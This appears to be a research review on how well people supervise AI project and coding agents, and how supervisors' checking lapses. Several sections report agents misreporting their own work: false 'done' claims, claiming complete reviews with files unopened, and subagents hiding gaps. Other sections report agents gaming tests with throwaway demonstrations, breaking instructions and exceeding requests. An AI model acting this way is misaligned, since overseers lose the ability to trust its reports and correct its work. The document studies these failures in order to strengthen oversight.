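The hardest fault was one wrong symbol. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so a class ending at ten o'clock merged with one starting at ten.

Participants were confident whether or not they had found the fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they missed (79%). Seeing their first-round results didn't noticeably improve this. In the second round, average confidence was 3.94 for missed faults and 4.22 for resolved ones.

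Supervisors' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. People who generally rated themselves highly were not measurably more thorough than people who rated themselves low. So it is probably worth listening to a supervisor who reports checking one project less than usual, but a company can't identify its most careful supervisors by asking them.

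Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have caught the other faults. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they resolved the fault, compared with 43% where they missed it, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A company that measured supervision by clicks and keystrokes could therefore underrate its best reviewers.

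The share of silent faults that participants resolved rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of project work, a year of supervising an agent won't make someone good at finding its scheduling mistakes, and the ability to plan a project will matter more. Supervisors may lose that ability when an agent does the planning.

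### Where the review broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did with each silent fault. The table shows how far participants got with the 43 faults they missed. The right-hand column illustrates each stage with the invented email, which promises a client a feature for Friday although a task the feature depends on is delayed.

| How far the review got | Missed faults | With the client email |
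|---|---|---|
| Only the required automatic checks | 6 | The supervisor sees that the agent sent it without an error |
| Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | The supervisor rereads it, or asks the agent whether it is correct |
| A test of a real requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 | The supervisor confirms that the price matches the contract |
| Evidence of the fault, which the person misread | 5 | The supervisor opens the schedule, sees the late task and doesn't connect it with Friday |
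| Recognition of the fault, but no successful repair | 4 | The supervisor sends a correction with another date the team can't meet |

In 65 of the 71 cases, the person did something beyond the required checks, so nearly everyone would appear in an activity log as having reviewed the work. But only about half of them looked closely enough to have found the fault. In the billing task, for example, a participant could find the ignored refund only by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero, or by spotting the mistake in the code. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

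More than half of the misses therefore came from people who made an effort but never looked for anything in particular. Telling them to review the work would probably not have helped much, because they thought they already had. The five people who misread their own evidence are like the participants in the space-capsule experiment who opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

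Participants resolved 51% of silent faults in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but those checks more often led them to recognise the fault. One participant said that failing a task after feeling sure of it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Project supervisors rarely get feedback this good, because nobody tells them later which emails were wrong.

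### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

If people learn from experience, a visible failure should make them check more carefully for a while. Under the learning rule worked out earlier, the invented team would make 25 extra checks after one fault. But Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that the effect may disappear after a single correct result.

| When the silent fault appeared | Found and fixed | Share |
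|---|---|---|
| Before that round's visible failure | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Directly after the visible failure | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| After the visible failure and one correct task | 1 of 11 | 9% |

(The last two rows add up to 13 of 35, but the paper gives an overall rate of 40% after a visible failure, which would be 14.)

The difference between 50% and 9% was statistically significant (p = .046), and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from just six people, who all did the tasks in the same order. That order put the silent fault last in each round, when people may have been tired or keen to finish. For the people who met a silent fault directly after a visible failure, the silent fault came last only half the time.

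The first row of the table also makes the result harder to interpret. Detection fell far below the level of about 39% that would be expected if a visible failure made people more alert and the effect then wore off. Perhaps a correct result after a failure is especially reassuring, or perhaps these six people were unusually poor at finding these faults. If they had found three more, their rate would have been 36%, close to the expected level.

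The overall comparison showed no benefit from a visible failure, with 39% of silent faults resolved before one and 40% after. This isn't a clean test either, because everyone kept the same order in both rounds. Half of the "before" cases therefore came in the second round, after every participant had already seen a visible failure in the first.

The researchers called the evidence suggestive, which is fair. It is one of the few results that give a number for when checking lapses, but the number is too unreliable to use. A better experiment would randomly vary the number of correct tasks between the failure and the silent fault, with far more than six people in each group.

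### Plans and test results as substitutes for review

Dhanorkar and Passi conducted their 17 interviews with developers in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most of the developers never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. They relied on reviewing the result, and they had four shortcuts to avoid reviewing it in full.

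Some developers checked finished work by rereading the plan they had approved and assuming that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," said one. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers did most of their supervision at the planning stage so that they would have less to do later. This is sensible if agents keep to their plans, but a developer in that study described agents as "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

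The second shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. However, *Building to the Test* (2026) found that when coding agents could use the tests while they worked, they passed them by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration. The software library they were supposed to write was missing or unused.

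People would also have to judge whether the tests were right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. They were right about correct assertions 74% of the time but about incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

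Developers also skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd, and they trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to inspect everything. Some developers used them selectively. One approved every line of code that was part of a larger system, while others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, is more reassuring. It describes developers who plan carefully and supervise actively, though they may not always read the code. But most of this evidence is self-reported, and the participants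 who missed silent faults also believed that their work was fine.

### Rare faults

Silent faults appeared in a third of the tasks in the experiment, but a good project agent might make one mistake in a hundred. Research on visual search suggests that people find a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

In the original experiment on the low-prevalence effect, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target in a series of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards.

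A finished schedule or report stays in view until the supervisor moves on, as a medical image does for the expert reading it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such images with the signals in older vigilance studies, which appeared briefly and then vanished. The classic complacency experiments found poor monitoring only when people had other tasks, but people miss rare targets even when searching is their only task.

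Researchers have offered several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find a target become readier to answer that there isn't one. Eye-tracking studies show that people often fail to look directly at a rare target, and sometimes look straight at it and dismiss it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also miss them because their minds wander. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else.

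People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare. The researchers concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect as well. They asked participants about mind wandering but did not control it, so they couldn't fully establish that it caused the misses.

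These experiments involved no machine to trust. A supervisor who isn't complacent about the agent could therefore still miss rare faults, because checking hundreds of similar items is dull.

The low-prevalence effect can't explain the misses in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, because two-thirds of the agent's outputs were faulty, counting the visible failures. People still missed 61% of the silent faults. Someone searching for a T knows exactly what to look for, but these people's main difficulty was working out what might be wrong. The rarity of faults could make this worse for project supervisors, but none of these studies measured by how much.

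When an agent's work contains fewer faults, a supervisor is more likely to miss each one but misses fewer in total, unless the share missed grows faster than the faults become rare. At the original miss rates, a person who searches 1,000 images misses 35 targets if 500 images contain one, but only 3 if 10 do.

### Records of real code reviews

Software projects keep public records of reviews, so researchers can look for declining scrutiny outside the laboratory. A developer or agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, and someone usually reviews it before merging it into the program.

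*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in the first seven months of 2025. It compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Median time from request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

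Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, with 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that reviewers approved reflexively as their workload grew. Approval of pull requests written by people fell during the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

The researchers acknowledged that they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, which is a large gap in this evidence. If it had improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and have less to comment on. Comparing it with human-written code doesn't settle the matter, since better agents would also raise approval only for the agents' code. The researchers reported that reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but each reviewer's experience also grows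 over time, so the two are hard to separate.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that individual comments had not become shorter, less technical or less constructive. It also found that approval rose gradually, and that a straight line fitted the trend better than a series of sudden jumps. Individual reviewers could still have stopped checking abruptly, because the trend combines many of them, and if they stopped at different times, average approval would rise gradually.

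*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend in another set of records. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. Both findings could be true, because more pull requests may get a human review while experienced reviewers become quicker to approve. In the notation used earlier, *c* would be rising while *d* might be falling.

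Agarwal and colleagues also showed how much such results depend on the definition of independent review. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if these cases count as independent, and less if they count as authors reviewing their own work. The same ambiguity applies to a project supervisor who gives an agent a task and then reviews the outcome.

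Other software also does much of the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but people took part in only 42% of those reviews. About 30% of all the requests therefore had a recorded human review, though some people may have read the code without leaving a comment. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent.

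*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of merged requests had needed a reviewer's feedback or direct changes. The rest may have been good enough to accept as they were, or nobody may have looked closely. But an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. Neither finding shows how many faults reviewers missed. Measuring that would require planting faults in the work or tracking later breakdowns.

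### Schedules and client messages

Code is in some ways the easiest kind of finished work to review. A programmer can run it, try an awkward case and see the result within seconds. When a failure keeps recurring, engineers can write an automatic check for it. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week project in which one expert repeatedly wrote such checks, so that the agents' later work had to satisfy rules based on their earlier mistakes.

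Software can check some things about a schedule, such as whether any task starts before the one it depends on has finished, or whether anyone has 60 hours of work in a week. But it can't check whether a developer's estimate of two days is realistic, and nobody will know for certain until the two days are over. So a schedule that passes every automatic check may still be misleading, like code that passes an incomplete set of tests.

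Client messages contain even less that can be tested, and the closest evidence about them comes from medicine. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits removed them before "sending", according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) adds that doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

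These were qualified people reviewing short texts in their own field, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so neither inexperience nor the rarity of faults obviously explains what they missed. However, the study was small, and its patients were simulated, so errors couldn't harm anyone. In real use, health professionals don't simply accept what the AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts, although many of the unused drafts were for messages that nobody answered.

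The detection rates from programming can't be applied directly to project work. They ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks in a single experiment, and project supervisors have some advantages over the participants in that experiment. Supervisors may know the client and the team, and can often spot an absurd date at a glance. Developers and clients may also object to a mistake that the supervisor missed.

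Reviews of project work probably fail in the same way, because the failure didn't depend on anything peculiar to code. People looked over work that seemed complete, without asking what specifically might be wrong with it, and felt confident afterwards. Finding faults is also harder for project supervisors, because they may not have the information they need. The programmers' task brief listed every requirement, so they had everything they needed to find the fault, but the email about Friday's feature gives no sign of the task that has slipped. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and they are clearly right about messages like that one.

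## How project agents differ from the automation that was studied

Much of the laboratory evidence concerns automation that did one fixed job. In the flight simulation, the software watched four gauges, people could see the pointers for themselves, and every failure ended within ten seconds. A project agent does many jobs, writes the reports its supervisor uses to judge it, and can make a promise whose consequences take a month to appear.

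Seven differences seem likely to matter. The directions in the table are mostly inferences, because few researchers have tested them on people who supervise agents.

| How project agents differ | Expected effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability varies by task and changes with updates | Worse checking, unless supervisors can see the change | Good evidence that it varies, indirect evidence on people |
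| The agent writes the reports on its own work | Worse checking | Good evidence of misreporting, little on how supervisors respond |
| Faults surface weeks later | Worse checking | Mostly reasoning |
| Nobody has to react within seconds | Milder problems with recovery, and easier to put off checking | Mostly reasoning |
| Outputs have no single correct answer | Harder to find faults, but perhaps more engagement | Some evidence each way |
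| One supervisor has many agents | Worse checking | Laboratory evidence on competing tasks |
| Recovery means undoing commitments | A different problem, and worse for promises to outsiders | A few recorded cases |

Little research has yet studied project work directly. In *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management*, Anghel and Cioara (2026) found 242 records and kept 30 studies, most of which used prompts with OpenAI's GPT models. They judged the field to be exploratory. The best evidence on how agents fail therefore comes from benchmarks and from coding agents.

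### How agents fail at running projects

Masters and colleagues released the simulator Manager Agent Gym (MA-Gym) in October 2025. In an early test, they ran three managers built on GPT-5 through 20 workflows, five times each.

| How the manager worked | Goal completion | Adherence to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Took randomly chosen types of action | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned step by step about what to do next | 0.313 | 0.589 |
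| Assigned every task at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned everything at the start and never intervened again got the most done, so a supervisor who looked only at progress would have preferred it. But it broke more rules than the manager that reasoned as it went.

Newer models have done better on newer tests, though the scores aren't comparable. In *ClawArena-Team*, Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as managers that had to create and direct their own subagents. The best completed 74.4% of the tasks. No model was good at limiting its subagents' access, and even with the best one, subagents opened only about half the files they had permission to use.

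In *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents carried 11 professional projects from brief to final delivery. The projects came from real materials in fields such as finance, law and interior design, and new documents and client feedback arrived along the way. The agents did the work themselves rather than managing a team. The best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 79.8 out of 100 on the individual pieces of work but only 65.0 on the final package. All seven systems scored lower on the final package, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. A supervisor who approves each piece as it arrives may therefore think the project is in better shape than it is.

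Much of the trouble came from changes that the agents recorded but did not carry through. In one project, the client corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2 (in units of 10,000 yuan). The agent put the right figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. In an audit project, all seven systems dealt with the reviewers' comments directly, but only four updated the other documents the comments affected. So even after reporting a fault, a supervisor can't assume the agent has fixed it everywhere.

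### Reliability that changes out of sight

An agent that is good at one project may be poor at the next. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.1 on a forensic investigation and 54.6 on financial due diligence, so a month of good results from an agent on one kind of work is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

A model update can also change how an agent behaves, and therefore which errors its supervisor needs to look for. When Masters and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the manager agent broke tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often and added 26 times as many dependencies between tasks. With GPT-4.1, it had mostly sent messages and asked about status. A supervisor who had learned to look for badly worded messages would now need to look for wrong dependencies.

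Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, found that the stage at which progress reports are least accurate also differs between systems. They had agents handle simulated customer-service cases and label each reply with the stage the case had reached. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in over 90% of cases before making any changes and in almost 90% after finishing, but in only 6 to 12% in between. GPT-6 Astra, once the researchers disregarded a formatting error, was right every time in the middle but only 48% of the time at the end. A supervisor who had learned from the earlier models to ignore the middle reports and believe the final ones would, after switching to GPT-6 Astra, be ignoring the accurate reports and believing the unreliable ones. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't prove that the newer model alone caused the change.

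Variable reliability kept participants alert in the flight simulation, where they could see the variation. The red light that marked each caught malfunction came on 14 times in a good block and 9 times in a bad one. A project supervisor gets no such signal when a vendor changes the model. If the agent's messages look as polished as before, its reliability will seem constant, and participants monitored poorly when reliability was constant. An erratic agent may therefore keep supervisors checking only if they notice the variation, but this is an inference, because the experiment did not test hidden variation.

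### Reports by the agent on its own work

A pilot can check an autopilot against the altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height independently. A project agent reports on its own work, and the supervisor may have no other information about it.

The largest study of agents' failures in real use is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

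| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Made a mistake in running a command or tool | 2.9% |

(An episode can count in more than one row.)

Misreporting usually meant announcing success too early, such as saying that an upload or a test had worked when it hadn't. Its share of all episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes was falling, so the growing share doesn't show that misreporting became more common.

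In 91.5% of the cases where the logs showed a problem being resolved, the developer had to push back first. The method partly guarantees this result, which makes it weaker evidence that agents need human checking. An episode entered the data only if a developer objected, so an agent that corrected itself before anyone complained would usually not appear. The method also leaves out every false report that the developer believed.

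Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided that second problem by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Many of these reports also described real work. In an earlier part of the study, one agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. A project agent could similarly report that it had told the client about a delay when it had written to someone who no longer worked there.

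Agents also misreport how much they have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five review jobs, one of which was to turn a software team's backlog into a sprint-planning brief. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files.

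| What the agent's report said about coverage | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| It had opened every file, and it had | 32% |
| It had read everything, but it hadn't | 58% |
| It had not read everything | 77% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, but their supervisors would at least have known to look further. The researchers designed the jobs to require thorough reading because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour. These rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a routine status report.

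Agents' reports of incomplete or failed work seem to be more reliable than their reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Wang and colleagues' study is an exception, since most of the wrong progress labels in it understated how far the work had got.

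False reports of completed work probably make supervisors check less, because a supervisor who learns from experience will count each believable report as another success. None of these studies measured this effect.

### Slow faults and work without a countdown

Delay in discovering faults makes it harder to learn which agent to trust. Suppose a vendor replaces the model every four weeks and a typical fault takes three weeks to discover. The team will discover faults from a model's first week while still using it, but the other three-quarters will be discovered after the vendor has replaced it, when they are little help in judging the agent the supervisor now has. In the flight simulation, by contrast, anyone who caught a failure knew at once what had failed.

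The delay between an error and its effects also leaves time to correct it. A wrong date in a plan for March may do no harm if someone corrects it in February. The agent may also correct some errors itself. In one DeliverBench project, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a required workbook, noticed the omission during the next piece of work and rebuilt the workbook, with 3,327 rows of transactions.

The slower pace should make recovery problems milder than in the experiments. It could also help people check, since the participants who caught the wrong diagnosis in the space-capsule experiment were the ones who slowed down.

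But a check that can wait is easy to postpone, and a slow supervisor can hold up a project. In MA-Gym, the manager that reasoned step by step took an average of 46.9 simulated hours per workflow, largely because later tasks had to wait for people to finish earlier ones. A real supervisor who took a day over each approval would soon face time pressure from the developers waiting for it, and the quickest way to relieve that pressure would be to approve without reading.

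### Work with no single right answer

A gauge reading is either within its limits or not, but two good project managers could write different release plans that might both work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of generative AI often have no correct answer to compare its output with.

This makes faults harder to recognise, particularly if the work looks complete. Someone reviewing it quickly is more likely to notice a missing section than poor judgement. On average, the DeliverBench systems scored 75.8 for completeness but only 54.4 for usability, so they covered what the client asked for more often than they produced something the client could use. Anghel and Cioara describe a similar result from 2023, when Barcaui and colleagues compared a project plan by GPT-4 with one by a human manager. GPT-4's plan had broad coverage and a consistent format, while the human's showed better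 judgement of the particular situation.

The supervisor may also lack the expertise to judge the work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a project manager who assesses an agent's proposed technical design on time and budget without knowing whether it is secure. That manager could check every proposal and still approve an insecure one.

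DeliverBench breaks open-ended work into questions that have answers, and its AI judge agreed with experts on 93% of the decisions in three projects. But the benchmark needed 4,313 criteria for 11 projects, or about 390 each, which is more than a supervisor would write for a weekly report.

Users of Claude Code reject the agent's plans far more often than its requests to run commands, so people may pay more attention when they are asked for an opinion. Open-ended work could therefore keep supervisors more engaged while making them worse at finding faults.

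### Many agents and one supervisor

If the invented software team ran three agents that each produced 40 items a day, checking everything at 6 minutes an item would take 12 hours. A supervisor with 4 hours to spare could check at most a third of the items. Skipping the rest might be sensible, but the competing work would probably also worsen the checks the supervisor still did, as it did in the complacency experiments.

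People's own sense of how many agents they can handle may not be reliable. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people running several coding agents at once, asked participants how many they would be comfortable supervising. But the people who missed silent faults in the programming experiment also felt comfortable.

One solution is to have a single agent manage the others and report to the supervisor. This gives the supervisor less to read but adds a layer of reporting. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to use subagents and prohibited others from doing so. The agents with subagents were more likely to open every file. When their reviews were still incomplete, they did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

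More agents don't necessarily give more independent opinions. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs and reinforce one another's errors. If three agents agree that Friday is achievable because all three read the same outdated tracker, their agreement is no extra evidence that it is. A supervisor who takes it as confirmation will see less reason to check than one who heard from a single agent.

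### Recovery when other people are involved

Disconnecting an autopilot gives the pilot control of the aircraft, but a supervisor who switches off a project agent still has to deal with every commitment it has made.

In coding, most failures are easy to fix. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of 16,118 episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. When Yang and colleagues traced what happened after users challenged a false report, the median case took three more messages from the user and under six minutes of the agent's time.

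Those 11 cases are few but relevant to project work, because only one was confined to the code. Four affected the state of the project, such as its release or its history, and five affected systems outside it. Most of a project agent's work is also outside the code, so hard-to-reverse failures could easily make up more than the 0.07% found in coding, although nobody appears to have counted them in project work.

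Commitments also raise the question of who takes the blame. Masters and colleagues worried that an organisation could blame a human worker for a failure caused by the agent's management, a problem called the "moral crumple zone". A supervisor who might be blamed this way could check more carefully for self-protection, or could hesitate to reopen a commitment and admit that it was wrong. The effect on recovery is therefore partly social, and it can't be predicted from the experiments on stuck valves and failed navigation aids.

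### Whether agents need less checking than autopilots

Most of these differences are likely to make supervision worse, but project agents, unlike older automation, can explain a decision, ask when they are unsure and have other software check their work. The autopilot on the Boeing 747 that lost engine power kept correcting without telling the crew why. A project agent could write, "The payment component has used six of our eight spare days." Someone who receives that message may need to check less than the crew did.

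How much less depends on whether the explanation is true and whether the agent gives it when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents' stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove their actions, and that a user may in practice have no way to find out why an agent changed its plan. Relying on agents to ask questions has a similar weakness. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, but fewer than one in five of the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' study acknowledged the gap. A question or an admission is therefore a good reason to check an agent's work, but the absence of both isn't yet a good reason to skip the check.

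Software checks have the best evidence. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of what the agent did. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. People in the programming experiment fixed only 39% of silent faults, and although the tasks were different, the gap is large enough to take seriously.

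Such a detector could change the best policy for the invented team. On the earlier figures, 1% of client emails are faulty, and a 6-minute check that finds half the faults is worthwhile as long as the fault rate stays above 0.5%.

| Share of faults that software removes first | Emails still faulty | Average time saved by a human check | Worth 6 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12 minutes | Yes |
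| 40% | 0.6% | 7.2 minutes | Yes |
| 50% | 0.5% | 6 minutes | Break-even |
| 87% | 0.13% | 1.6 minutes | No |

If the software removed more than half the faults, the supervisor would be right to stop reading these emails routinely.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor still finds half of the faults the software misses, but the true share could be higher or lower. Yang and colleagues' detector compares a report with the agent's records, so it would accept a report that correctly repeats an outdated tracker. A supervisor who had talked to the developer might easily catch that fault, in which case human checks would remain worthwhile for longer. But if the software misses mostly subtle faults that people also miss, a human check would be worth even less than the table shows.

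To show that agents need less human checking, researchers would have to measure three things in real project work. The first is how often an agent asks a question or gives a warning when it is about to make a serious mistake, which they could test by planting conflicting facts. The second is the share of faults that software catches, with separate figures for faults that show up in the records and faults that only a person could know about. The third is how many of the remaining faults a supervisor finds.

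The decisive test would randomly assign teams to full or reduced human checking and compare their total losses, including the time spent on checks. It would have to run long enough for slow faults to appear and for the vendor to update the model at least once.

A team could hardly do this alone. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of emails still contain a fault, it would need about 600 consecutive emails without a fault, and someone would have to check each one thoroughly enough to be sure. At three client emails a day, that would take 200 working days, and an update to the model could make the earlier results irrelevant. A vendor with 200 such customers could collect the same number in a day, although the average fault rate across all of them might not hold for any particular team.

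## Measures that keep supervisors checking

A team has to keep its supervisor's checks effective until it can show that its agent needs less human checking. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this, mostly in simulations and on simpler tasks than project work, but apparently none have been tested on supervisors of project agents.

| Measure | What it should change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
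| Failures during training | The expectation that the automation is right | Tested in a process-control simulation |
| Periods of manual work | Inattention during long automated runs | Tested in a flight simulation |
| Planted faults | The expectation that there is nothing to find | Tested in visual search, and widely used at airports |
| Displays of the underlying data | Poor understanding of the automation's advice | Tested in an air traffic simulation |
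| Prompts that describe consequences | Missing facts at the moment of approval | Tested with simulated agent requests |
| A judgement before the agent's answer | The pull of an answer already on the screen | Tested with other AI advice |
| Rotation, probing questions and skill upkeep | Fatigue, passive approval and lost skill | Proposed for agents |

### Practice with failures

Warning people that automation can fail does little by itself. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated life-support system like the one in the space-capsule experiment, except that the automated aid's alarms could fail as well as its diagnoses. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and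 these students got feedback on how many faults they had detected.

In the main session, the aid missed two more faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

| Result | Warned only | Warned and had practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second | 22% | 18% |
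| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The percentages are rough because there were only 23 students, but the difference at the first missed fault was statistically significant. Practice with missed alarms didn't help with the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same group, students who practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but looked no harder for faults while the aid was silent. A project supervisor would therefore need to practise with both an agent that fails to mention a late task and one that proposes an impossible date.

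The students who had only been warned caught up after one real failure, so the training mainly protected against the first one. That matters a lot if the first failure is a client email that takes up 40 hours. Project supervisors may also learn less from real failures than the students did, because the failures may go unnoticed. The students practised and were tested on the same day, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

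### Periods of manual work

A team can also hand the automated task back to the person for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. This group detected significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes than participants whose gauges had stayed automated.

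The manual period worked in both versions of the experiment, one in which everyone got it and one in which only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did. The second version takes less time from people who are still checking well, but a team would first need a way to measure how well each person checks.

Ten minutes out of 90 is a modest amount of time. A project supervisor might do the equivalent by building the schedule by hand one week in nine. That would also bring the supervisor up to date on the project and exercise planning skills that may otherwise fade. But the experiment showed only that people watched gauges better for 40 minutes, so nobody knows whether a week of planning would improve the next eight weeks of checking.

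### Planted faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so a team could plant some known faults for supervisors to find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this approach with people searching for rare letters. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but they didn't look at more letters before giving up.

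Planted faults may help people find only faults of the same kind. In another experiment, when every planted target was a T, people got no better at finding Os. Similarly, planting wrong dates in an agent's schedules might help a supervisor find wrong dates but not missing tasks.

The share of planted displays in the eye-tracking experiment was also high, at a quarter. To match it, the invented software team would have to add about 13 planted items to the agent's 40 a day, and checking the planted items would take 78 minutes a day.

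Airports plant far fewer faults. Their X-ray machines insert images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images from one European airport, which added them to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted faults can measure how well people check, but it doesn't show that planting them improves checking.

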